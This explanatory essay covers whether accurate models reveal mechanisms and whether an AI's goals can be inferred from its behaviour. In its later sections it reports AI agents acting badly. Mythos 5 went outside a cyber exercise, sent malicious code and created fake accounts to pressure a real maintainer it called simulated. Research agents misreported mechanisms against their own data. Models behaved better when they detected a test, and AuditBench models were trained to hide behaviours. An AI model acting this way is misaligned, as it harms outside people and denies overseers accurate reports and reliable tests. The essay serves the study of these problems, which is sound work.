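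The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that prediction can lead to understanding, but only with evidence that connects the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and thinks it matters more than whether we can see inside the model. The first example is a very simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board became segregated. This is a "how-possibly" explanation, because it shows that mild preferences could be enough to segregate a city. Showing that they actually do so requires evidence from real cities, and later studies of real populations provided some limited evidence.

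Sullivan then compares three equally opaque networks. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs, and it can add to our understanding because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. The second predicts diseases from medical records, but its predictions partly reflect doctors' earlier decisions to order tests, which weakens its link to the diseases themselves. The third predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although it relied partly on grooming and on how people present themselves in such pictures.

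Background knowledge alone does not establish the link, though. We also need evidence that the particular network uses the features this knowledge describes. Doctors know what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, but one network that detected it had partly learned to identify the hospital.

A third view treats knowledge as a matter of degree, so that a system knows more if it answers a wider range of questions correctly. This is close to the position of the philosopher James Woodward, which Rowan discusses. Woodward asks whether we can use a model to work out what would happen if we changed something, and accepts that this may be possible only within limits. This view fits surrogate models best, because they rarely succeed or fail completely. For example, Pangu-Weather responds realistically to a large patch of low pressure but not to a tiny error. Counting correct answers is not enough, however,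 because a large table of stored answers would also score well. The questions have to differ from the training data in ways that are relevant to the mechanism.

### What an explanation of the model can add

Researchers often try to learn about a phenomenon by explaining a model of it after training, for example by finding which inputs affected a prediction most. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe this as a chain:

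f ← h ← g

Here f is the phenomenon, h is a model that approximates it, and g is an explanation that approximates the model. Researchers can check whether h predicts the right outcomes (reliability) and whether g describes h correctly (faithfulness). Neither check compares the workings of h with those of f.

Oh and Jin give three cases. In the first, networks detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays partly from the markers that distinguish left from right. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches did. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, so ordinary testing revealed the problem.

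In the second case, ill patients lie or stand differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test, so a network that relied on positioning would pass every test on new patients. Testing the network on an ill patient in a healthy patient's position would show whether it relies on positioning, but these hospitals have no such patients. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way.

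In the third case, two models match the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one uses the same steps as the phenomenon. Both are perfectly reliable, and both can have a faithful explanation, so testing for reliability and faithfulness cannot identify the one with the right structure.

This last case proves less than it seems to, because Oh and Jin count "counterfactual organisation", meaning what would happen if things were different, as part of a phenomenon's structure. A model that was right for every possible input would already have much of that organisation right, and only the internal steps would remain unknown. Many practical questions do not depend on those steps. Oh and Jin also conclude only that reliability and faithfulness cannot establish the structure by themselves. They accept that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which other evidence would then need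 to support.

Researchers can build some of the missing knowledge into the network. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, argues that a generic network does not represent its target in the scientific sense, but that a theory-based design can make it do so. Oh and Jin reply in effect that such a design guarantees the right structure only down to the level of detail that the modeller specified. Below that level, the network can still use steps that the modeller did not choose.

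### The inference, premise by premise

The inference from accuracy to knowledge has four premises. Each is doubtful in at least some cases:

1. *The test cases are new to the model.* A standard benchmark for binding affinity overlapped heavily with the training data, whereas weather forecasts for later years are at least about days that the network has never seen.
2. *A model with the mechanism would do well on them.* A protein's measured shape can depend on contacts within a crystal that no model receives as input, and the version of Pangu-Weather with the more realistic error growth made much worse forecasts.
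3. *A model without the mechanism would do badly.* Copying the most similar training complex came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate on familiar complexes, and ACE reproduced past climates while confusing the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature.
4. *What the model has learned will carry over to other questions.* AlphaFold 2 could recognise well-formed proteins but not choose the more stable of two real shapes, and a version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather well but failed on the strongest storms.

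The third premise is the most problematic. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a model can also be accurate because of an accident in the training data or a stable correlation that nobody has explained. An accidental pattern may disappear in a new data set, but a stable correlation can hold through many tests.

### The no-miracles argument

Philosophers have long debated a similar question, whether a scientific theory's success shows that it is true. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam defended realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true, as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) saw networks as a threat to realism because they succeed with "naked predictions",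 numbers with no account of what exists.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?*, take the opposite view. They argue that if Putnam's argument is sound, a version of it also applies to systems such as AlphaFold 2. A later paper by two of them, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), concerns "quasi-representations", which capture features of a target without being about it in the way a theory is. The argument runs as follows, where S means that a model is successful, M that it captures its target, and F is how often such models succeed:

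1. P(S | M, F) is high.
2. P(S | not M, F) is low.
3. Therefore, P(M | S, F) is high.

The frequency matters because the first two premises are not enough. If hardly any models capture their targets, most of the successful ones may have succeeded in some other way. Write p for the first probability, q for the second and R for the frequency of success. Bayes' rule then gives

P(M | S) = p(R − q) / [R(p − q)]

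Suppose half of all models of some kind succeed, including 95% of those that capture their targets. If only 10% of the others succeed, there is an 89% chance that a successful model captures its target. If 40% of the others succeed, the chance is only 35%. The argument from success is therefore weak wherever shortcuts often work, as they do on familiar test cases.

The standard reply to Putnam is that false theories have been successful too. The philosopher Larry Laudan published a list of them in 1981. A well-known example is Augustin Fresnel's theory that light consists of waves in an invisible medium called the ether. It implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. An experiment confirmed this surprising prediction, but the ether does not exist. Many realists answer that Fresnel was right about the part of the theory that produced the prediction, since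 light does interfere as waves do. A similar answer applies to networks such as GraphCast, whose success may be evidence that it has learned how wind and pressure are related without being evidence that it has learned the forces behind them.

Another reply comes from Bas van Fraassen, whose position Musgrave describes in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism* as the leading version of the view that science need not seek truth. Van Fraassen argued that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the surviving ones succeed. This reply seems to apply even better to networks, because training selects them for their fit to data.

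In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) develop this objection by arguing that most successes of neural networks, even on new data, are closer to "accommodation" than to "prediction". Philosophers say that a theory accommodates the evidence it was built to fit and predicts other evidence, and many think that predicted evidence supports a theory more strongly. Pizzochero and Ratti trained a small network to detect breast cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on 34,904 images from another hospital that stained its slides differently. The chance that it ranked a cancerous image above a healthy one fell only from 98% to 94%, but the network still relied on patterns it had been trained to recognise.

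To measure this, they calculated how far each new image was from the ten most similar training images in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. They found similarly low values for ESM-2, a protein language model, when it correctly filled in hidden amino acids in proteins that entered a database five years after its training data ended.

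A low value is hard to interpret, though, because it could mean that the network had learned what matters. A network that had learned to ignore the stain would place images from both hospitals close together. Correct answers on new images from the first hospital had almost the same values as correct answers on images from the second.

Pizzochero and Ratti see a dilemma for the no-miracles argument. If only pure predictions count as success, networks have no successes. If success under new conditions also counts, training already explains it, so there is no miracle. The second part is not convincing, because training explains why a network fits the first hospital's images but not why the same rule works at the second. Pizzochero and Ratti also say that success at the second hospital should make us more confident that the network has learned features of the cancer and not just of the stain.

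### When varied tests count against a shortcut

We can work out roughly how much a series of tests should change our minds. Let pᵢ be the chance that a model with the mechanism passes test i, and qᵢ the chance that a model with a shortcut passes it, in each case given that it passed the earlier tests. If a model passes them all, then

odds of mechanism afterwards = odds before × (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × …

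Suppose the odds that a model has learned the mechanism start at 1 to 9, and it passes five tests that a model with the mechanism would pass 90% of the time and one using a shortcut would pass 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, each pass triples the odds, which end at 27 to 1, a 96% chance that the model has the mechanism. But if all five tests depend on the same correlation, a shortcut model that passes the first may pass the rest as reliably as a model with the mechanism would. In that case the last four passes add no evidence, and the chance is 25%.

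Varied tests therefore help most when they break different correlations. Hakim and Masanam's four experiments on Pangu-Weather are good evidence because a single shortcut is unlikely to produce all four of tropical waves, storms, wind adjustment and hurricanes. Sometimes researchers have to create cases that break a correlation, as Clark and colleagues did when they simulated warm oceans with randomly chosen carbon dioxide levels.

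A large network with many narrow rules may also pass a wide range of tests, as long as each test resembles something in its training data. As training sets grow, it becomes harder to find tests unlike the training data, a problem that also affects Boltz-2's good results on cancer mutations. Even a convincing series of successes is evidence only about the processes the tests involved.

### Research agents that explain their results

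Unlike a weather model, an AI research agent can say why it thinks its result is right. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, an ICML workshop paper, Eulig (2026) tested whether such explanations are correct. The agents simulated muons and electrons passing a light detector buried in ice. They had to find a way to use the arrival times of the light to tell the two kinds of particle apart.

A muon leaves a long, straight track, and the part that points its light at the detector produces a sharp first burst. An electron sets off a shower of particles, whose light is more spread out in time. One measure known to work is the share of photons, or particles of light, that arrive within a short time W of the first:

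f(W) = photons arriving within W of the first / all photons

This share is higher for muons when W is about a nanosecond. Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. Newer models have since replaced all three. One group of agents got an open-ended question, a second got a list of steps to follow, a third got the measure itself, and a fourth got background information that was partly false.

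Eulig looked for cases where an agent's method reproduced its reported result, but the agent's explanation conflicted with its own data or went beyond what the data supported.

| Instructions | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five required steps | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Known measure supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
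| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

The abstract on ICML's website gives the last figure as 4 of 8. The full paper excludes one Gemini episode because its result was wrong too. The agent reported that the particles were almost completely separated at 10 metres, but its method did barely better than chance at that distance.

The three failures on the open-ended question involved the same mistake. Each agent calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of an event's own duration. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents wrongly concluded that electrons produce the sharper first burst. Electron events had about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. These late photons made the event longer, so most of the others fell within its first quarter. In the agents' own data, the share of photons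 arriving within one nanosecond of the first was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

One episode mainly shows that an agent can correct one false claim and then make another that its own data contradict. All five Opus agents checked and rejected the false background claim that electrons would have the larger early share. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and explained that the muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons. Eulig defines honesty as revising a belief when the data contradict it, so the explanation was a lapse in honesty as well as a wrong account of the mechanism.

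The study is small and covers a single simulation, and Eulig classified all the episodes alone. One of the seven cases is also doubtful. A Gemini agent called the spread of arrival times a robust indicator even though its own run at 25 metres had reversed the order, but data pooled from many runs supported the claim. The results show that such failures occur, but not how common they are.

### Explanations as evidence

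A numerical prediction is evidence only about the conditions in which someone tests it, while an explanation can apply much more widely. If muons produce a larger spread because of their long tracks, the same should be true at other distances, and one more simulation can check this. Eulig proposes routinely turning the agent's explanation into a prediction for a condition that the agent did not use to support it, then simulating that condition. This test caught four of the seven cases, and comparison with the known measure caught the other three. However, Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, and an explanation that passes may still be wrong.

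Explanations also have a weakness that measured predictions lack, because a language model that has read a great deal of physics can explain a mechanism correctly without using it. Two Opus agents that followed the required steps gave a correct description of how secondary electrons along a muon's track produce late light. This mechanism implies that a very short time window should work best, but neither agent chose one. Eulig did not check whether the explanations reflected how the agents had reached their results. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent has used the mechanism, unless the agent also makes a choice or a new prediction that depends on it.

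## Whether a system's goals can be inferred from good performance

Several goals can lead an AI agent to behave the same way in training, just as several mechanisms can fit the same data. People often infer the goal from the behavior anyway, as they infer mechanisms from accurate predictions. But an agent that does what its developers want in thousands of training episodes may not have the goal they intended. The difference shows only when conditions change and the goals lead to different actions.

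The formal results come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a reward to each situation or action. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

### Two goals in one corridor

Suppose an agent starts on square 4 of a seven-square corridor. In training, a coin is always on square 7, at the right-hand end. An episode finishes when the agent reaches the coin or the right-hand end. The coin is worth w to the agent and the right-hand end is worth 1 − w, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%.

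In training, the agent gets both rewards at once after three steps, so going right is worth

0.9³w + 0.9³(1 − w) = 0.729

for every value of w. An agent that cares only about the coin and one that cares only about the end therefore act in the same way and get the same score, however many episodes we watch.

Now we move the coin to square 2. Going left is worth 0.81w, because the coin is two steps away, and going right is worth 0.729(1 − w). The agent should go left if w is above about 0.47 and right if it is below.

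Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the general condition. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and tries to recover the reward function behind it. Let V(s) be the total reward, discounted for delay, that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows the policy π. The policy is optimal if, for every state s and every action a,

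Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. In other words, the action that the policy chooses must lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for every policy, because both sides are then zero. Any mixture of two rewards that meet the condition also meets it, which is why training left w completely open in the corridor.

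### Separating a goal from the planning behind it

Ng and Russell studied agents that act optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption because they wanted to infer the preferences of people, who make systematic mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

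p(R) = π

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy, π, still does not see the reward or the planner behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Their one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

That planner is an absurd account of most agents, but preferring simple explanations does not exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and by this measure the absurd accounts are very simple. The table shows three that fit any policy.

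| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 for anything else |

Each account needs little more than a description of π itself, so hardly any explanation can be shorter. A realistic account of a person's aims and biases would probably be longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward in any account produces another with the opposite goal, the same behaviour and about the same complexity. In the corridor, an agent that seeks the coin acts exactly like one that aims to avoid the coin but always picks its worst option, even if we move the coin.

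This ambiguity could have serious consequences for anyone who acts on the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann show that pursuing the wrong reward can lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake. Their argument about simplicity is less rigorous, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and they can argue only that the result holds for "reasonable" languages. The theorem also covers only behaviour. Developers of an AI system know how they trained it and can inspect its activations, and this evidence may favour one account over another.

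### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on this problem used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents often missed it and went to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues something its developers did not intend.

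Agents failed less often if the coin was sometimes in a random place during training. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that fairly little variety could be enough. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could then find them anywhere. Training the climate emulator ACE on randomly chosen carbon dioxide levels improved it in a similar way, since both changes break a correlation in the training data.

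Partial success can be hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin was moved. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and its higher score could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

These experiments show clearly that the agents had not learned to pursue the coin, but it is less clear what they had learned instead. The rules "reach the end of the level" and "keep moving right" produce the same behavior in most levels. A level where the path to the end first leads left would help distinguish them.

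### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can train a language model to have a particular hidden behaviour and then check whether an auditor can find it. They then know the right answer, as they do for orbits. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained the behaviour into half of the models with example conversations and into the other half with invented documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

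The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering of the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
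| Chat and continuations of plain text, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |

How a model had learned its behaviour made a large difference to how easy it was to audit, even when the behaviour was the same. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents. It helped much less with models trained on conversations, and most of that benefit disappeared when the models had been trained more effectively not to confess.

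Different tests also found different behaviours, so a model that passes one kind of audit may fail another. With ordinary chat, the auditor identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With the automated test conversations, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 audits and the deference in 41.

Tools for reading or steering the models' activations raised the average success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, and did not help on the harder ones. This was partly because the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes ignored useful evidence or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. It is also much weaker than current models, so these success rates are not an upper limit on what audits can achieve.

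Researchers know how the models in AuditBench behave, but not necessarily what goals the models have. A model trained to flatter people may not have flattery as a goal. Behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training may also be easier or harder to find than ones researchers add deliberately.

### What a model says and what it does

Asking a model about its intentions is easier than auditing it, but its answers may not predict what it will do. A security incident in July 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to compare a model's answers with its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise in retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting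 incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Its reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulator without internet access:

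1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
3. They let the model continue the task, and recorded whether it went on with the attack.
4. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

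After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

In this experiment, the model's answers to the questions showed that it could recognise the harm, but the replays showed that this recognition did not stop it. Anyone who judged the model by its answers would have expected it to stop. The questions worked rather like a probe that finds information a network does not use.

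Five other models also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But the result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in three models, all from Anthropic.

The attacks do not establish that Mythos 5 had the goal of harming people. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the underlying motive was probably to complete the task. This fits the behaviour better than a wish to cause harm,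 particularly since an explicit prohibition usually worked. But they had little information about the model's training, so their account of how this tendency arose is a hypothesis.

They also tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

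| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

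The last two models have the same perfect record, but apparently for different reasons. If their written reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack more often when an attack is easier, while Opus 5.5 would not. This is a realistic case of underdetermination that the attack rate alone would not have revealed. However, the written reasons are also model output and may not reflect what determined each model's choice.

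### Systems that can recognise a test

A language model can often find signs in its instructions that it is being tested, whereas a weather model receives the same kind of numbers whether or not anyone will check its forecast. A language model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it detects a test will give the same results in every test the second one detects. Those tests never vary the one condition that separates the two models, which is whether a test is detected. Kepler's rules were untested in a similar way, because nobody had observed the planets orbiting a sun of a different mass.

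AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 4 Argon included a remark that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

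In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that developers need to measure "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same whether or not the model suspects a test. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for internal signs of test awareness in automated audits of Mythos 5.2. The signs appeared to be linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no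 estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

An intervention can measure this more directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat and, for some runs, added one sentence to the instructions saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
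|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If these results hold up, mentioning the test reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths but hardly changed Fable 5.1's. The evidence is thin because the experiment took only a couple of days and the table covers one task. The sentence mentioning the test may also have reduced cheating by implying that it was unwelcome, regardless of whether a check seemed likely. A version of the sentence that discouraged cheating without mentioning a test would help separate these explanations.

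Test awareness is a greater problem for good results than for bad ones. A model may behave well because it is responding to the test, but harmful behavior shows at least that the model is capable of it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because in the July incident the model's reasoning described a real person as simulated.

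### Whether there is a true goal to find

Goals also differ from physical mechanisms in that it is less clear what the right answer would be. Newton's law holds whether or not a network has learned it, so researchers can compare the network's formula with the law.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we often predict a system by taking the "intentional stance", treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If we assume a chess program wants to win, we can expect it to protect its queen, even if we know nothing about its code. In Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and well, and there is no hidden fact about its goal beyond the pattern in what it does and would do.

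This view makes some of the ambiguity harmless. The agent that seeks the coin and the one that hates the coin but always picks the option it likes least would act the same way in every possible corridor. Dennett could treat them as one agent under two descriptions and prefer the description on which the agent is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann would call that preference a normative assumption that observed behaviour cannot supply. The two positions are compatible because Dennett gives a reason to make the assumption without claiming that the data prove it.

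But the two descriptions can lead to different predictions if someone changes the agent's internals. Suppose the agent has separate parts for valuing outcomes and for choosing actions, and its developers replace the second part with one that always picks the outcome the agent values most. An agent that valued the coin would still go to it, while one that hated the coin would now avoid it. The agent would then have a goal that its past behaviour does not reveal. If a network has no such separate parts, there may be no fact about its goal beyond how it behaves.

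Dennett's view also doesn't solve the more ordinary problem in CoinRun. Seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level are different patterns of behaviour, even though they look the same in the training levels. To know which pattern an agent has, we still need to know what it would do in other levels.

Some systems have no single goal that predicts their behaviour well. Mythos 5's answers fitted a concern for the maintainer, but its actions did not. It may be better to describe the model as having separate tendencies, some active when it answers questions and others when it works on a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that the training meant to make it behave well may have generalised differently to these two situations. Networks that play Othello using collections of narrow rules are comparable.

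### How varied evidence narrows the possibilities

Despite the impossibility results, people infer each other's goals every day and are often right, because they assume that others are at least roughly rational. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that most methods for inferring rewards also assume some form of rationality. Some assume that the agent always acts optimally, and others that it makes random mistakes but chooses better options more often.

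With an assumption of this kind, varied behaviour can tell us a great deal. An optimal agent in the corridor goes for the coin if

w / (1 − w) > 0.9^(distance to end − distance to coin)

If it goes left when the coin is two steps away and the end is three, w must be more than about 0.47. If it then goes to the end in a longer corridor, where the end is three steps away and the coin is ten, w must also be less than about 0.68. More combinations of distances would narrow the range further, but repeating the original training episodes would not have narrowed it at all.

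Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more general result for agents that choose partly at random. If π(a | s) is the probability that such an agent takes action a in state s, then every reward that explains its behaviour has the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here λ sets the amount of randomness, γ is the discount for delay, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The function v can be anything, because a larger reward now can exactly offset a smaller one later. Watching the agent pursue the same reward in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount, determines the reward up to a constant. In the earlier invented example with the inputs s and c, a second ratio between them similarly removed the ambiguity.

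The result requires that the reward stay the same in both environments and that the observer know how the agent plans. A model that acts differently when it detects a test can violate the first condition. We could instead define a reward that depends on whether there is a test, but learning that reward would require observations of the model when it does not suspect one.

Several methods from the study of surrogate models are useful here. For example, researchers can separate correlated cues, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the end of the level. With language models, they could independently vary how much a situation looks like a test and how much the model could gain by misbehaving. If misconduct depended mainly on how much the situation looked like a test, good test results would be weak evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

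Interventions used on scientific models can also help researchers study a system's goals. Editing a model's instructions or records can show whether it responds to a particular fact, as the replays of the July incident did. Researchers might also weaken a model's internal representation of being tested, much as they weakened GraphCast's cyclone feature. They would have to check that this changed nothing else, because steering can have unexpected effects. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made the audits less successful.

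A test of goals equivalent to the inductive bias probe would give a model new tasks in which the suspected goals lead to different actions. These tasks should also remove any obstacles that could explain good behaviour. GPT-5.5 attempted no deliveries in the 100 exercises, but it mostly cited practical difficulties in its reasoning. Repeating the exercises without those difficulties would test whether it has any other reason not to attempt a delivery.

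Weather researchers can test models on record-breaking storms because these occur naturally, and a bad forecast made only for research does no harm. Evaluators of AI agents most want to understand how an agent behaves when it has a real opportunity to cause serious damage and nobody is watching, but they must not create that situation. They have to rely instead on simulations and records of ordinary use, and the simulations become less informative as models get better at recognising them.
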